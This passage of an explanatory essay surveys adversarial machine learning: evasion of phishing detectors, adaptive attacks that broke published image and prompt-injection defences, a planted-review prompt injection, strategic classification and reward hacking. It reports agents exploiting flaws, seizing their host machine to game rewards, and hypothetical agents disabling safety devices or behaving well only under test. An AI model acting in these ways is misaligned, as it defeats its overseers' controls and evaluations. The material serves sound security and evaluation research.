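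*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports this. It tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers removed the logo, which left a logo-based detector with nothing to compare. One wrote "facebook" in capitals and a different font. Others exploited the way the detector worked, for example by leaving out the login form it expected. When Ji and colleagues made their own changes to logos, both visible alterations and optimised perturbations seriously weakened the logo-based detectors. The strength of the models therefore doesn't explain why some criminals stick to simple tricks; these criminals seem to have had little need for anything better.

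A 2021 anti-phishing contest suggests that mathematics may not be what limits attackers. Contestants had to get past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Researchers seldom account for effort or money. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none included human effort.

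This evidence doesn't prove that attackers never use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues say they "cannot prove it (yet)", and a successful attack of that kind might leave no trace in an incident database. Attackers who avoid gradients can also still optimise against the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats, which takes more attempts than using the gradient.

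*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that most lacked the tools to protect their models, detect attacks or respond to them. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on fewer interviews, found that machine-learning practitioners knew few of the attacks well. Practitioners who lack these tools or this knowledge may miss attacks that do occur.

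*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that poisoning and evasion (altering an input to get a wrong answer) happen in practice, but less commonly than ordinary security incidents such as botnets and the theft of computing resources. Respondents who dismissed an attack often did so because their system's setup made it infeasible. They also tended to confuse harmless failures with ones an attacker had caused, so their reports could overcount or undercount attacks. Even a perfect survey of companies would not measure p, because p is a share of inputs.

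To find real cases, Raff and colleagues instead took documented attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue, and added several well-known papers that claimed to be practical, for a total of eight cases. Criminals clearly profited in only one, in which fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Most of the others were the work of researchers, such as a printed pattern on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition but is conspicuous to people. The selection understates how often people attack models, because Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone. They therefore excluded Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist messages, and other simple attacks of the kind that Apruzzese and colleagues consider typical.

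The evidence is also older than its publication dates suggest. Ji and colleagues collected their phishing sites between July 2021 and July 2023, and the eight cases date from 2021 or earlier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others. Data this old can't show whether attackers have changed their habits as tools for automating a search have become cheaper. The data also come mainly from detectors of phishing and other fraud, so they are a poor guide to how often people attack chatbots.

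### Securing the surroundings

Attackers face a whole system, not just a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The top layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as floods of queries, and don't necessarily use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may be unable to tell which action triggered the response. Someone who steals the model from the last layer and finds an input that fools it still has to get that input past the other three layers.

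Security therefore depends on where a developer deploys a model as well as on the model itself. Vandenburgh (2023) makes a philosophical version of this argument in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. He asks when a user can know that a model's answer is correct, and adopts a common view that knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been wrong. People can know that they are looking at a zebra in a zoo, even though someone could have painted a mule to look like one. That possibility matters only where such tricks are likely. Similarly, Vandenburgh argues, a model need not withstand every attack, but it must not operate where a successful attack is likely. A developer can meet this condition by making the model more robust or by keeping attackers away from it.

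If attacks are common enough, however, they undermine even correct answers. A user who sees a genuine photograph on a site full of convincing fakes may correctly believe that it is real without knowing that it is.

Vandenburgh's test concerns the likelihood of an attack, but a designer also has to consider how much harm an error would do. A one-in-a-million chance of attack may not stop hospital staff from knowing what an X-ray shows, yet it might be intolerable in a system that controls a dam. The break-even formula handles this better because it can give more weight to a more harmful error.

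Controlling access is often cheaper than making a model more robust, and it also covers attacks that a more robust model would miss. Raff and colleagues point out that an intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis would find it much easier to alter the medical record than to alter a scan undetected. They suggest that a company might require a credit card before letting anyone query its model, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. For the tax office, they recommend in-person registration and a cryptographic key. Even with a better face classifier, the office would still have relied on faces, which criminals can copy from photographs.

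Some systems can't keep attackers out. Vandenburgh makes an exception for social media, where anyone can post and the people who run fake accounts have good reason to become sophisticated. Antivirus makers have a similar problem because they sell copies to everybody, including people who write viruses. Raff and colleagues discuss Cylance, a product whose list of trusted files could be worked out from the software itself. Adding text from that list to a malicious program made the detector treat it as harmless. They consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case.

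They are less convincing on poisoning, which they rate as unrealistic or impractical for the average company, partly because an attacker who must alter a lot of data could spend his time better elsewhere. They recommend cryptographic signatures that reveal any later change to a training example or its label. This is sensible for a company that collects and labels its own images, but it doesn't protect against a web page that was already malicious when the developer first downloaded it. The experiment with 250 documents suggests that an attacker may not need to write many such pages.

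## How robustness claims and security claims are tested

To use the break-even formula, a developer needs each model's error rate on ordinary inputs and its error rate under attack. She can estimate the first by running the model on a sample of ordinary inputs and counting its mistakes. The error rate under attack is much harder to establish, because it depends on which attacks she tries, and someone else may later find a better one. Several published defences seemed to stop many attacks until other researchers retested them and found that they stopped almost none.

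### Averages, attacks and proofs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C to see how image classifiers cope with poor conditions. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The quantity they wanted to estimate is

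E[P(f(c(x)) = y)],

where c is a corruption, P is the probability that the model f labels a corrupted image correctly, and E is the average over corruptions.

Suppose a model mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 images with artificial fog added. Its measured error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9.4% to 10.6%. The developer can expect a similar error rate on new images from the same distribution, meaning similar scenes with the same artificial fog. The interval doesn't account for any difference between artificial and real fog.

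The result also depends on how the test combines the scores. ImageNet-C counts all 15 corruptions equally, but a carmaker in a snowy country might want to give snow more weight. To make the corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each one by those of AlexNet, an older network. On this scale, where lower is better, AlexNet scores 100 and the newer ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much worse each network did on corrupted images than on clean ones, the newer networks had hardly improved, if at all.

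A security claim depends on worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that the model would still label correctly under the best attack the rules allow. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, explain that running an attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If an attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images, the worst-case accuracy on those 1,000 images is at most 60%, but a better attack might lower that bound to 5%. Testing a million images would measure the first attack's success rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much better another attack could do.

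A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer. The proof is short for a linear classifier, whose answer depends only on the sign of the total w·x + b. If an attacker may change each input number by at most ε, he can change the total by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Suppose the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 40 and the total for some image is 5. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can move the total by at most 4, so no attack within the limit can change the answer, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. With ε = 0.15, the attacker can move it by up to 6, and the certificate no longer holds.

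Certificates for deep networks usually rely on cautious estimates, so they may fail to certify an image that is safe. Suppose a method proves that the model will label 250 of the 1,000 images correctly whatever the attacker does, and the model is known to mislabel 400 others under attack. The worst-case accuracy on these images is then between 25% and 60%, because the remaining 350 are undecided. In 2018, Mosbach and colleagues reported that the proven lower bounds were usually too small to be useful unless developers trained a network specifically to increase them, and that the methods did not yet work on datasets as large as ImageNet.

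A certificate applies only to the changes it specifies. A certificate for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST would not cover the altered backgrounds described earlier. A certificate also applies only to the images that someone has checked. To claim that about a quarter of future images will be safe, the developer has to assume that they come from the same distribution as the 1,000 she tested, so her claim combines a proof with an ordinary statistical estimate.

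### Who moves first

Suppose a spammer can either misspell words or put his text in a picture, and a filter can check for only one of these tricks. If the spammer chooses first, the filter's designer can check for that trick and stop all his messages. If the designer chooses first, the spammer can use the other trick and get them all through.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a distribution of inputs, which the defender can train and test on as she would with foggy images. Testing against a fixed list of attacks, even attacks written by criminals, is therefore statistically the same kind of test as ImageNet-C, a benchmark of images corrupted by effects such as fog.

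Testing a model on a fixed set of examples no longer works if the attacker responds to the model. If a(f) is the attack that someone computes against model f, the designer can collect examples of a(f) and train a new model, g, that handles them all. But g will then face a(g), and the designer may learn little from her examples of a(f) about how well g will do.

Programs that were supposed to detect adversarial examples could recognise attacks designed without the detector in mind, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of them with attacks that took the detector into account. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided this cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. A detector that can be broken this way fails as a proactive defence, which has to anticipate attacks, but it may still be useful as a reactive defence, which its owner updates after seeing what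 attackers do.

Gilmer and colleagues also suggest a compromise for researchers who cannot compute the worst case. They would choose several kinds of change that leave an image's content recognisable, train the model on some of them and test it on the rest. Gilmer and colleagues consider this more reliable than trying to measure worst-case accuracy by experiment, though still limited. The test would expose a model that had only learned to handle the kinds of change it was trained on. But the researcher chooses the test changes without examining the finished model, which an attacker would do before choosing an attack.

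### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Researchers need them because a defence can block a standard search for errors without removing the errors. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels before the image is classified. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing a direction and put it back when checking the result.

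In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness to attackers who knew everything about the model, and none offered a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for designs that deprive the attacker of useful gradients. Keeping to each defence's own threat model, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

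Readers can sometimes spot a weak test from the reported numbers. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence appears stronger against a more powerful attacker, such as higher accuracy against an attacker who knows the model's internals than against one who doesn't. This can't be true of the best possible attacks, because the better-informed attacker can ignore the extra information and copy the other. Such a result suggests that the search for errors got stuck.

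Mosbach and colleagues tested a defence called logit squeezing on MNIST. The defended model kept 70.6% accuracy under a standard attack that used its exact gradients, but only 54.1% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model. An attacker with the exact gradients could also have used SPSA, so 70.6% was already too high. Mosbach and colleagues then reran the first attack with more and larger steps and 10,000 random starting points, and accuracy fell to 5.0%.

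Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs. One is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Another sign is that random sampling finds errors where following the gradient finds none. The absence of these signs doesn't show that a defence works.

Researchers began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but this did not solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried to test them this way, and circumvented them all. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Developers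 who test their own work may also stop too soon, because they hope the attack will fail.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

A defence called adversarial logit pairing performed very differently from one test to another. A classifier gives each possible label a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a network on pairs of images, each an original and a version altered by an attack. Besides penalising wrong labels, they added a penalty that grew with the difference between the two images' logits. They wanted the network to treat an altered image like its original.

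They tested it on ImageNet against attackers who knew the model, could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and wanted a particular wrong label. The network labelled 27.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.9% for their version of ordinary adversarial training and 0.7% for an undefended network. They tried eight attacks, each with at most ten steps.

This is the defence behind the 7.1% threshold mentioned earlier, the share of the time attackers would have to be present for it to be worthwhile. Gilmer and colleagues give that figure with a graph credited to Kannan and colleagues, although it does not appear in the text of *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The published accuracies suggest a higher threshold. Kannan and colleagues report 72% accuracy on ordinary images for the defended network, and Athalye and colleagues give 78% for a standard network of the same design.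 The defence would then lower accuracy by 6 percentage points on ordinary images and raise it by 27.2 under attack, which gives a threshold of 6/(6 + 27.2), or about 18%. The undefended network in the graph may have been less accurate than 78%, so the two thresholds don't necessarily conflict.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. When they increased the number of attack steps in the accompanying evaluation code from 20 to 100, accuracy fell significantly. Their own version of the attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced its chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. The defence had made the loss change more erratically around each image, which slowed the search for errors but did not stop the attack from finding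 them.

If the defended network is right on only 0.6% of attacked images, the defence can raise accuracy under attack by at most 0.6 points. If it also lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 6 points, attacks must make up at least 6/6.6 of all inputs, or about 91%, for the defence to break even on overall accuracy. Few systems receive such a high proportion of hostile inputs.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in their own paper came from different models, which they had not released. The new attack therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in another released model, trained on a smaller dataset, Tiny ImageNet. The model's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% under a longer attack with larger steps, and to 3.6% when the attack also tried 100 random starting points.

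Mosbach and colleagues found that the method helped in some cases. On CIFAR-10, it gave 10.7% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best model that used adversarial training alone. On MNIST, adding it to one form of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 88.2% to 89.9%, but adding it to another lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that attackers had got past adversarial logit pairing, but they tested whether it made a model's predictions more stable as an image gradually changes. They used their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which consists of sequences of gradually changing images. In one sequence, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. Their measures include how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next and how much the model's five most likely labels change. On a version of the benchmark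 made from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing reduced both kinds of instability by about 40%.

This is good evidence that the method makes a model's predictions steadier under small, ordinary changes, but not that the model makes fewer mistakes in fog or snow. These measures compare the model's answers with each other, not with the correct label, so a model that labeled every frame of a cat video "dog" would get a perfect stability score.

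The results of the attacks and the benchmark are compatible, since a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) also notes. A developer who wants steadier labels on video from a moving camera might reasonably use adversarial logit pairing, but shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker.

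### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers testing language models have repeated many of the mistakes they made with image classifiers. These tests mainly concern jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that developers usually test defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one.

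Nasr and colleagues used four methods. Three were automatic: following gradients, training another language model to write attacks, and an evolutionary search that kept the most successful attempts and varied them. The fourth was a public competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the scoring program had not misclassified them.

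| How the defence works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Uses a separate model to filter inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
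| Relies on a check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON, 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2%. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the 2% is the success rate of one fixed collection of attacks and the 96% is the rate after someone searched for new ones. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and these procedures differ.

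Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works, as tests of MELON show. MELON is meant to detect instructions planted in material that a model reads. It runs the model once with the user's real request and again with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the model attempts the same action both times, such as sending a particular email, the instruction probably came from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. An automatic search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this procedure, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description of MELON.

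Training a model on examples of attacks fails because the model learns to resist attacks that already exist, and the attacker then writes new ones. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when developers recomputed the attacks throughout training, so that each attack targeted the latest version of the model. Even then, the classifiers were protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

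People are still better than programs at some of this work. On selected cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors collectively succeeded every time. A typical person may not beat the search, because the competitors' result counts a success by any one of them. Still, a developer who tests only with automatic attacks may miss weaknesses that people will find.

These results are strong evidence that the 12 defences do not stop a determined attacker, but they don't show how often attackers will defeat the defences in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Many real attackers guess or use simple tricks, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can usefully block some of them. A company might sensibly install such a filter, as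 long as the company doesn't give a model access to private files on the assumption that the filter will always work.

### Why the evidence is getting harder to obtain

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a decade of work failed to solve even the simplified problem of small changes to images, and that language models are harder to study in nearly every respect. Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as an attack. Researchers limit how far an altered image may be from the original, because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. No such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a developer wants the model to withhold certain answers however the user asks for them.

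This also makes certificates difficult. To prove that a model is safe within a set of inputs, someone has to define the set and state exactly what the model must not do. "Any text" is too large a set for current methods, and "harmful" has no formal definition. A developer can still prove narrower claims about the surrounding system. For example, if an email assistant has no permission to delete messages, no planted instruction can make it delete one, though one might still make it write a misleading reply.

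The worst case is also harder to find for text than for images. An image can be changed by tiny amounts, so an attack can follow the gradient. Text has to change by at least a word or a symbol, and even a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Rando and colleagues report that manual attacks still outperform automatic ones at finding the worst inputs. An automatic attack that produces nonsense and fails may therefore show little about what a patient person could achieve.

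Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. They often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless. If a developer builds a filter that blocks whatever a certain model classifies as harmful, and a researcher uses a similar model as the judge, the filter will appear nearly perfect because the judge misses the same harmful answers that the filter lets through.

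A defence can get a perfect safety score by making the model refuse everything, so a test must also measure how useful the model remains. This used to mean checking accuracy on one task, but it is harder with chatbots because people use them for almost anything. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

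Rando and colleagues are right that these problems make progress hard to measure. But breaking a defence is still easier than proving that it works, because one clear example is enough to show that it fails. The 12 retests are therefore convincing, even though nobody has a complete definition of harm.

### What a paper should state

A paper should begin by explaining why its authors want to measure failures, because only one of the three common motives that Carlini and colleagues list involves a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim to improve security to describe at least one real system, what its attackers can do, and where their inputs come from.

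A robustness claim should include the test distribution, the weighting of its parts, and the error rate with a confidence interval. It should also include whether the model was trained on the corruptions used in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training because they want to know how models handle conditions absent from training.

Researchers who claim that a defence is secure should report the threat model, the attacks they tried, how much computing power they used and whether the attackers knew about the defence. If the defence causes more errors on ordinary inputs, they should explain why the intended users can accept the extra errors. Nasr and colleagues also recommend that researchers try to break their own defence by hand and release the code so that others can try. For a certificate, researchers should state the permitted changes and the share of test inputs that the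 proof covers.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* met several of these standards. Kannan and colleagues gave both security and scientific motives, said they had chosen a simplified threat model because it was easy to test, and warned that their defence had no certificate and was not enough to secure a real system. But they also called it the state of the art on ImageNet, while their experiments supported only a narrower claim about the short attacks they had tried. A longer attack on the same network could show that it was insecure without disproving that narrower claim.

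## Cases where it is unclear who seeks the violation

A threat model has to specify an adversary, but with language models it is often hard to tell who that is. The user may want the model to misbehave, or may be the victim of someone else who does. Sometimes no person wants the violation, but a training process or the model itself keeps finding ways around the rules.

### One leaked address

Suppose an online shop has a language model assistant that can look up orders and reply to customers. The shop requires the assistant to keep addresses private, but it writes "Maria Ortiz lives at 14 Mill Lane" where someone other than Maria can read it.

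A model could reveal someone's address by accident. Suppose a customer asks where his parcel is, and the model confuses two orders and gives him the address of another customer, Maria. He has no use for it, and nobody else was trying to get it.

The disclosure of Maria's address could also be the result of a jailbreak. Her former partner asks the assistant for the address and it refuses, so he pretends to be a courier, then a worried relative, until one of his stories works. In this case, the user is seeking the violation.

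In a prompt injection, the user is innocent. Suppose Maria's former partner wants her address leaked. Without ever speaking to the assistant, he writes a product review that contains instructions for it. A week later, another customer asks for a summary of the reviews, and the assistant follows the planted instructions and posts Maria's address as a public reply.

The shop needs to know which of these happened before it responds. After a jailbreak, it can close the former partner's account. But if it closes the account of the customer who asked for the summary, it punishes the wrong person and leaves the review online. Some precautions help whoever is responsible. If the assistant can open only the orders of the customer who is logged in, it can't confuse two customers, and nobody using another account can trick it into revealing Maria's address. A planted instruction might still expose the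 address of whoever asks for the summary, so the shop should also prevent the assistant from posting in public.

A neighbour who has received Maria's parcel by mistake is harder to classify. He asks for her address so that he can take the parcel round, not knowing that the shop has forbidden the assistant to reveal it. If the assistant refuses, he will give the parcel back to the courier, whereas the former partner will return with another story. How someone reacts to a refusal is fairly good evidence of whether he is seeking a violation. The reaction also matters directly to the shop, because someone who gives up after one refusal won't find the weak points in its defences.

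Developers try to prevent such leaks by training models on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of answers, and by filtering inputs and outputs. Qi and colleagues, responding to critics who sometimes cite jailbreaks as proof that these safeguards don't work, argue that the safeguards do reduce accidental harm and that researchers should measure this separately from resistance to attackers. Suppose extra training cuts accidental leaks from 40 in 10,000 ordinary conversations to two. The shop can truthfully claim 95% fewer accidental leaks, but if the former partner still succeeds nine times out of ten, it can't claim that Maria's address is safe from him.

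Maria's address might be in the phone book, and then the former partner gains nothing by getting it from the assistant. The disclosure is still a security failure, as with the naive bomb instructions, because the same story might get the assistant to reveal the address of a customer who isn't in the book. But it is a failure only if the shop actually requires the assistant to refuse. If the assistant needlessly refuses to discuss how sharp a knife is, a cook who rewords her question until it answers hasn't violated any requirement.

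### People who adapt to a model

Many people change their behaviour because of a model without wishing it any harm. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Contestant, whose true features are x, can present different features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). In a simple version, where a "yes" is worth 1 to him, he chooses x′ to maximise

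f(x′) − c(x, x′).

The Jury wants f(x′) to be the right answer for the original x.

Suppose a bank knows from past records that people with a credit score of at least 600 repay their loans and people below 600 don't. An applicant can raise his score cosmetically, for example by moving a debt into a relative's name for a month, at a cost of $10 per point. A loan is worth $400 to him, so he will buy up to 40 points. If the bank announces a threshold of 600, everyone who started at 560 or above gets a loan, and the bank loses money on those who started between 560 and 599. If it announces 640, only people who started at 600 or above get a loan, and the bank makes no mistakes.

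This differs from the worst-case problem described earlier, in which an attacker chooses an input to maximise the model's loss. The applicant's formula does not include the bank's errors. An attacker who wanted the bank to be wrong would also make good borrowers look bad, but no good borrower does this to herself. Worst-case planning would therefore be too pessimistic. Testing on last year's applications would make the bank's rule look more accurate than it is, because those applicants were not responding to this year's rule.

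Whether an applicant is an adversary depends on what he wants. An applicant who starts with a score of 570 and sincerely expects to repay wants a loan and doesn't need the bank to misjudge him, whereas one who plans to disappear with the money does. The bank may be unable to tell them apart, but both respond to its threshold in the same way, so it needs to know their intent only if it wants to report someone to the police, not to set the threshold.

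Treating everybody as an attacker can also harm honest people. With the threshold at 640, the bank classifies every applicant correctly, but a good borrower who starts at 600 has to spend $400 to be recognised as one. Applicants may also raise their scores by actually paying off debts, which could make them better borrowers. The model of Hardt and colleagues leaves this out because it defines the correct classification by an applicant's original features.

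They show that anticipating such behaviour is sometimes practical. They give efficient methods for learning a nearly optimal rule when the cost function belongs to a class they call separable. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is intractable under standard assumptions about computation.

### Training as a search for loopholes

Reward hacking can happen without a human attacker. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Siva Kumar and colleagues list reward hacking among unintentional failures, but training's search for high scores resembles an attacker's search for errors, because one way to get a high score is to find an error in the grader.

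Picking the highest-scoring attempts is enough to favour grading errors that raise the score. Suppose each score is the attempt's true quality plus a grading error, and that the two vary independently along bell curves of the same width. On average, an attempt that scores ten points above the mean will be only five points above it in true quality, and the other five points will come from grading error.

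Repeated training can make a rare shortcut common. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in one attempt in a million, and each round of training doubles the odds of the shortcut because it scores better than honest work. After 20 rounds, the odds are about even. After 30, the model takes the shortcut about a thousand times for every honest attempt. Real training is less regular, and it can't reinforce a shortcut that no attempt has found, but a large training run includes so many attempts that even a rare shortcut may turn up.

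OpenAI gives examples from its own training runs in a technical report of August 2026. In one task, an agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, had to recreate a program it could not see, using only comparisons between its version's outputs and the original's. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the program and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Another task required a post on a test website to show a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time that way. OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs and found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent as training went on.

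Siva Kumar and colleagues seem right to call this unintentional. The training algorithm would reinforce an honest solution as strongly as a violation if both scored equally well. When honest work can't succeed, as with the missing setting, only a workaround can earn the reward. Unlike someone defending against an attack, the developer also controls the search, and can stop it, read the attempts, repair the grader and start again. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed.

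But she should test the grader for more than accidental failures. A grader that is right about 999 of 1,000 ordinary submissions may still be a poor one, because submissions will not stay ordinary during training. It is better to have someone try to fool the grader before training begins. She also has to decide what counts as fooling it, which is hard because, as OpenAI observes, developers sometimes want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts.

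Training may also produce a model that looks for workarounds in places its developer never thought of. Once that model is in use, the model itself chooses actions that get it past a control, and the search is no longer one that the developer runs and can stop when she likes.

### When the AI is the adversary

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of tasks. It describes four areas of risk, distinguished partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

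| Risk area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI takes actions that it knows the developer didn't intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single agent at fault | Incentives, culture and so on |

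In the shop, the accidental leak is a mistake and the jailbreak is misuse. The prompt injection fits neither category well, because the user is a victim and the instructions came from someone else. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and don't cover everything.

They argue that without an adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. They expect it to work about as well for an AI's mistakes as for people's, and note that severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. The comparison may be too hopeful where many sites run copies of one model, since all the copies can make the same mistake at once.

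Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Suppose instead that the agent's written reasoning mentions the maintenance notice, but the agent overloads the line anyway because its training rewarded it for meeting demand. The agent now causes the damage knowingly, so this is misalignment as they define it. It doesn't follow that the agent was seeking to damage the line. The damage was a side effect, and the agent would have met demand equally well if the line had survived.

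Now suppose that engineers install a device to prevent overloads, and the agent disables it to keep meeting demand. Disabling the device is itself a violation, and the agent does it deliberately, even though its goal is only to meet demand. An agent that merely tolerated a harmful side effect can therefore become an adversary when a control interferes with its goal.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" even more broadly. In a footnote, they say they use a "very expansive notion" of knowledge for brevity, and they give a more precise definition later in the paper. The broad sense includes models that have learned an "instinctive" bias, models that learned in training to sincerely believe a harmful action is good, and models that cause harm without hiding it.

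Not all of these defeat ordinary testing, so it seems odd to call them all adversaries. A bias that affects one decision in a thousand, both in tests and in use, should show up about ten times in 10,000 tests. But if a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, 10,000 tests may reveal nothing. Shah and colleagues' own example of misalignment is closer to this second case, because the model gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong.

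The broad definition makes more sense for planning, because developers usually can't tell in advance whether a model has a simple bias or something worse. Besides trying to train the model well, Shah and colleagues propose treating it as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for somebody else, by limiting what it can do and monitoring what it does. Developers can take these precautions without deciding what the model knows. When investigators describe a past failure, though, they should say whether the model sought the violation, foresaw it or merely had a bad habit, because these call for different repairs.

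### Does it matter who is in charge?

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that researchers should drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. His main reason is that AI systems are turning from tools into agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to do something by itself. After that first instruction, the agent's behavior may look the same as if it had started on its own.

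He adds that the technical work overlaps. Developers have to monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment, and many of the same tools work for both. Looking for a hidden trigger that someone planted in a model is similar to looking for circumstances in which a model would misbehave on its own. A message from one AI that leads another to misbehave is much like a jailbreak, except that a person usually writes the jailbreak.

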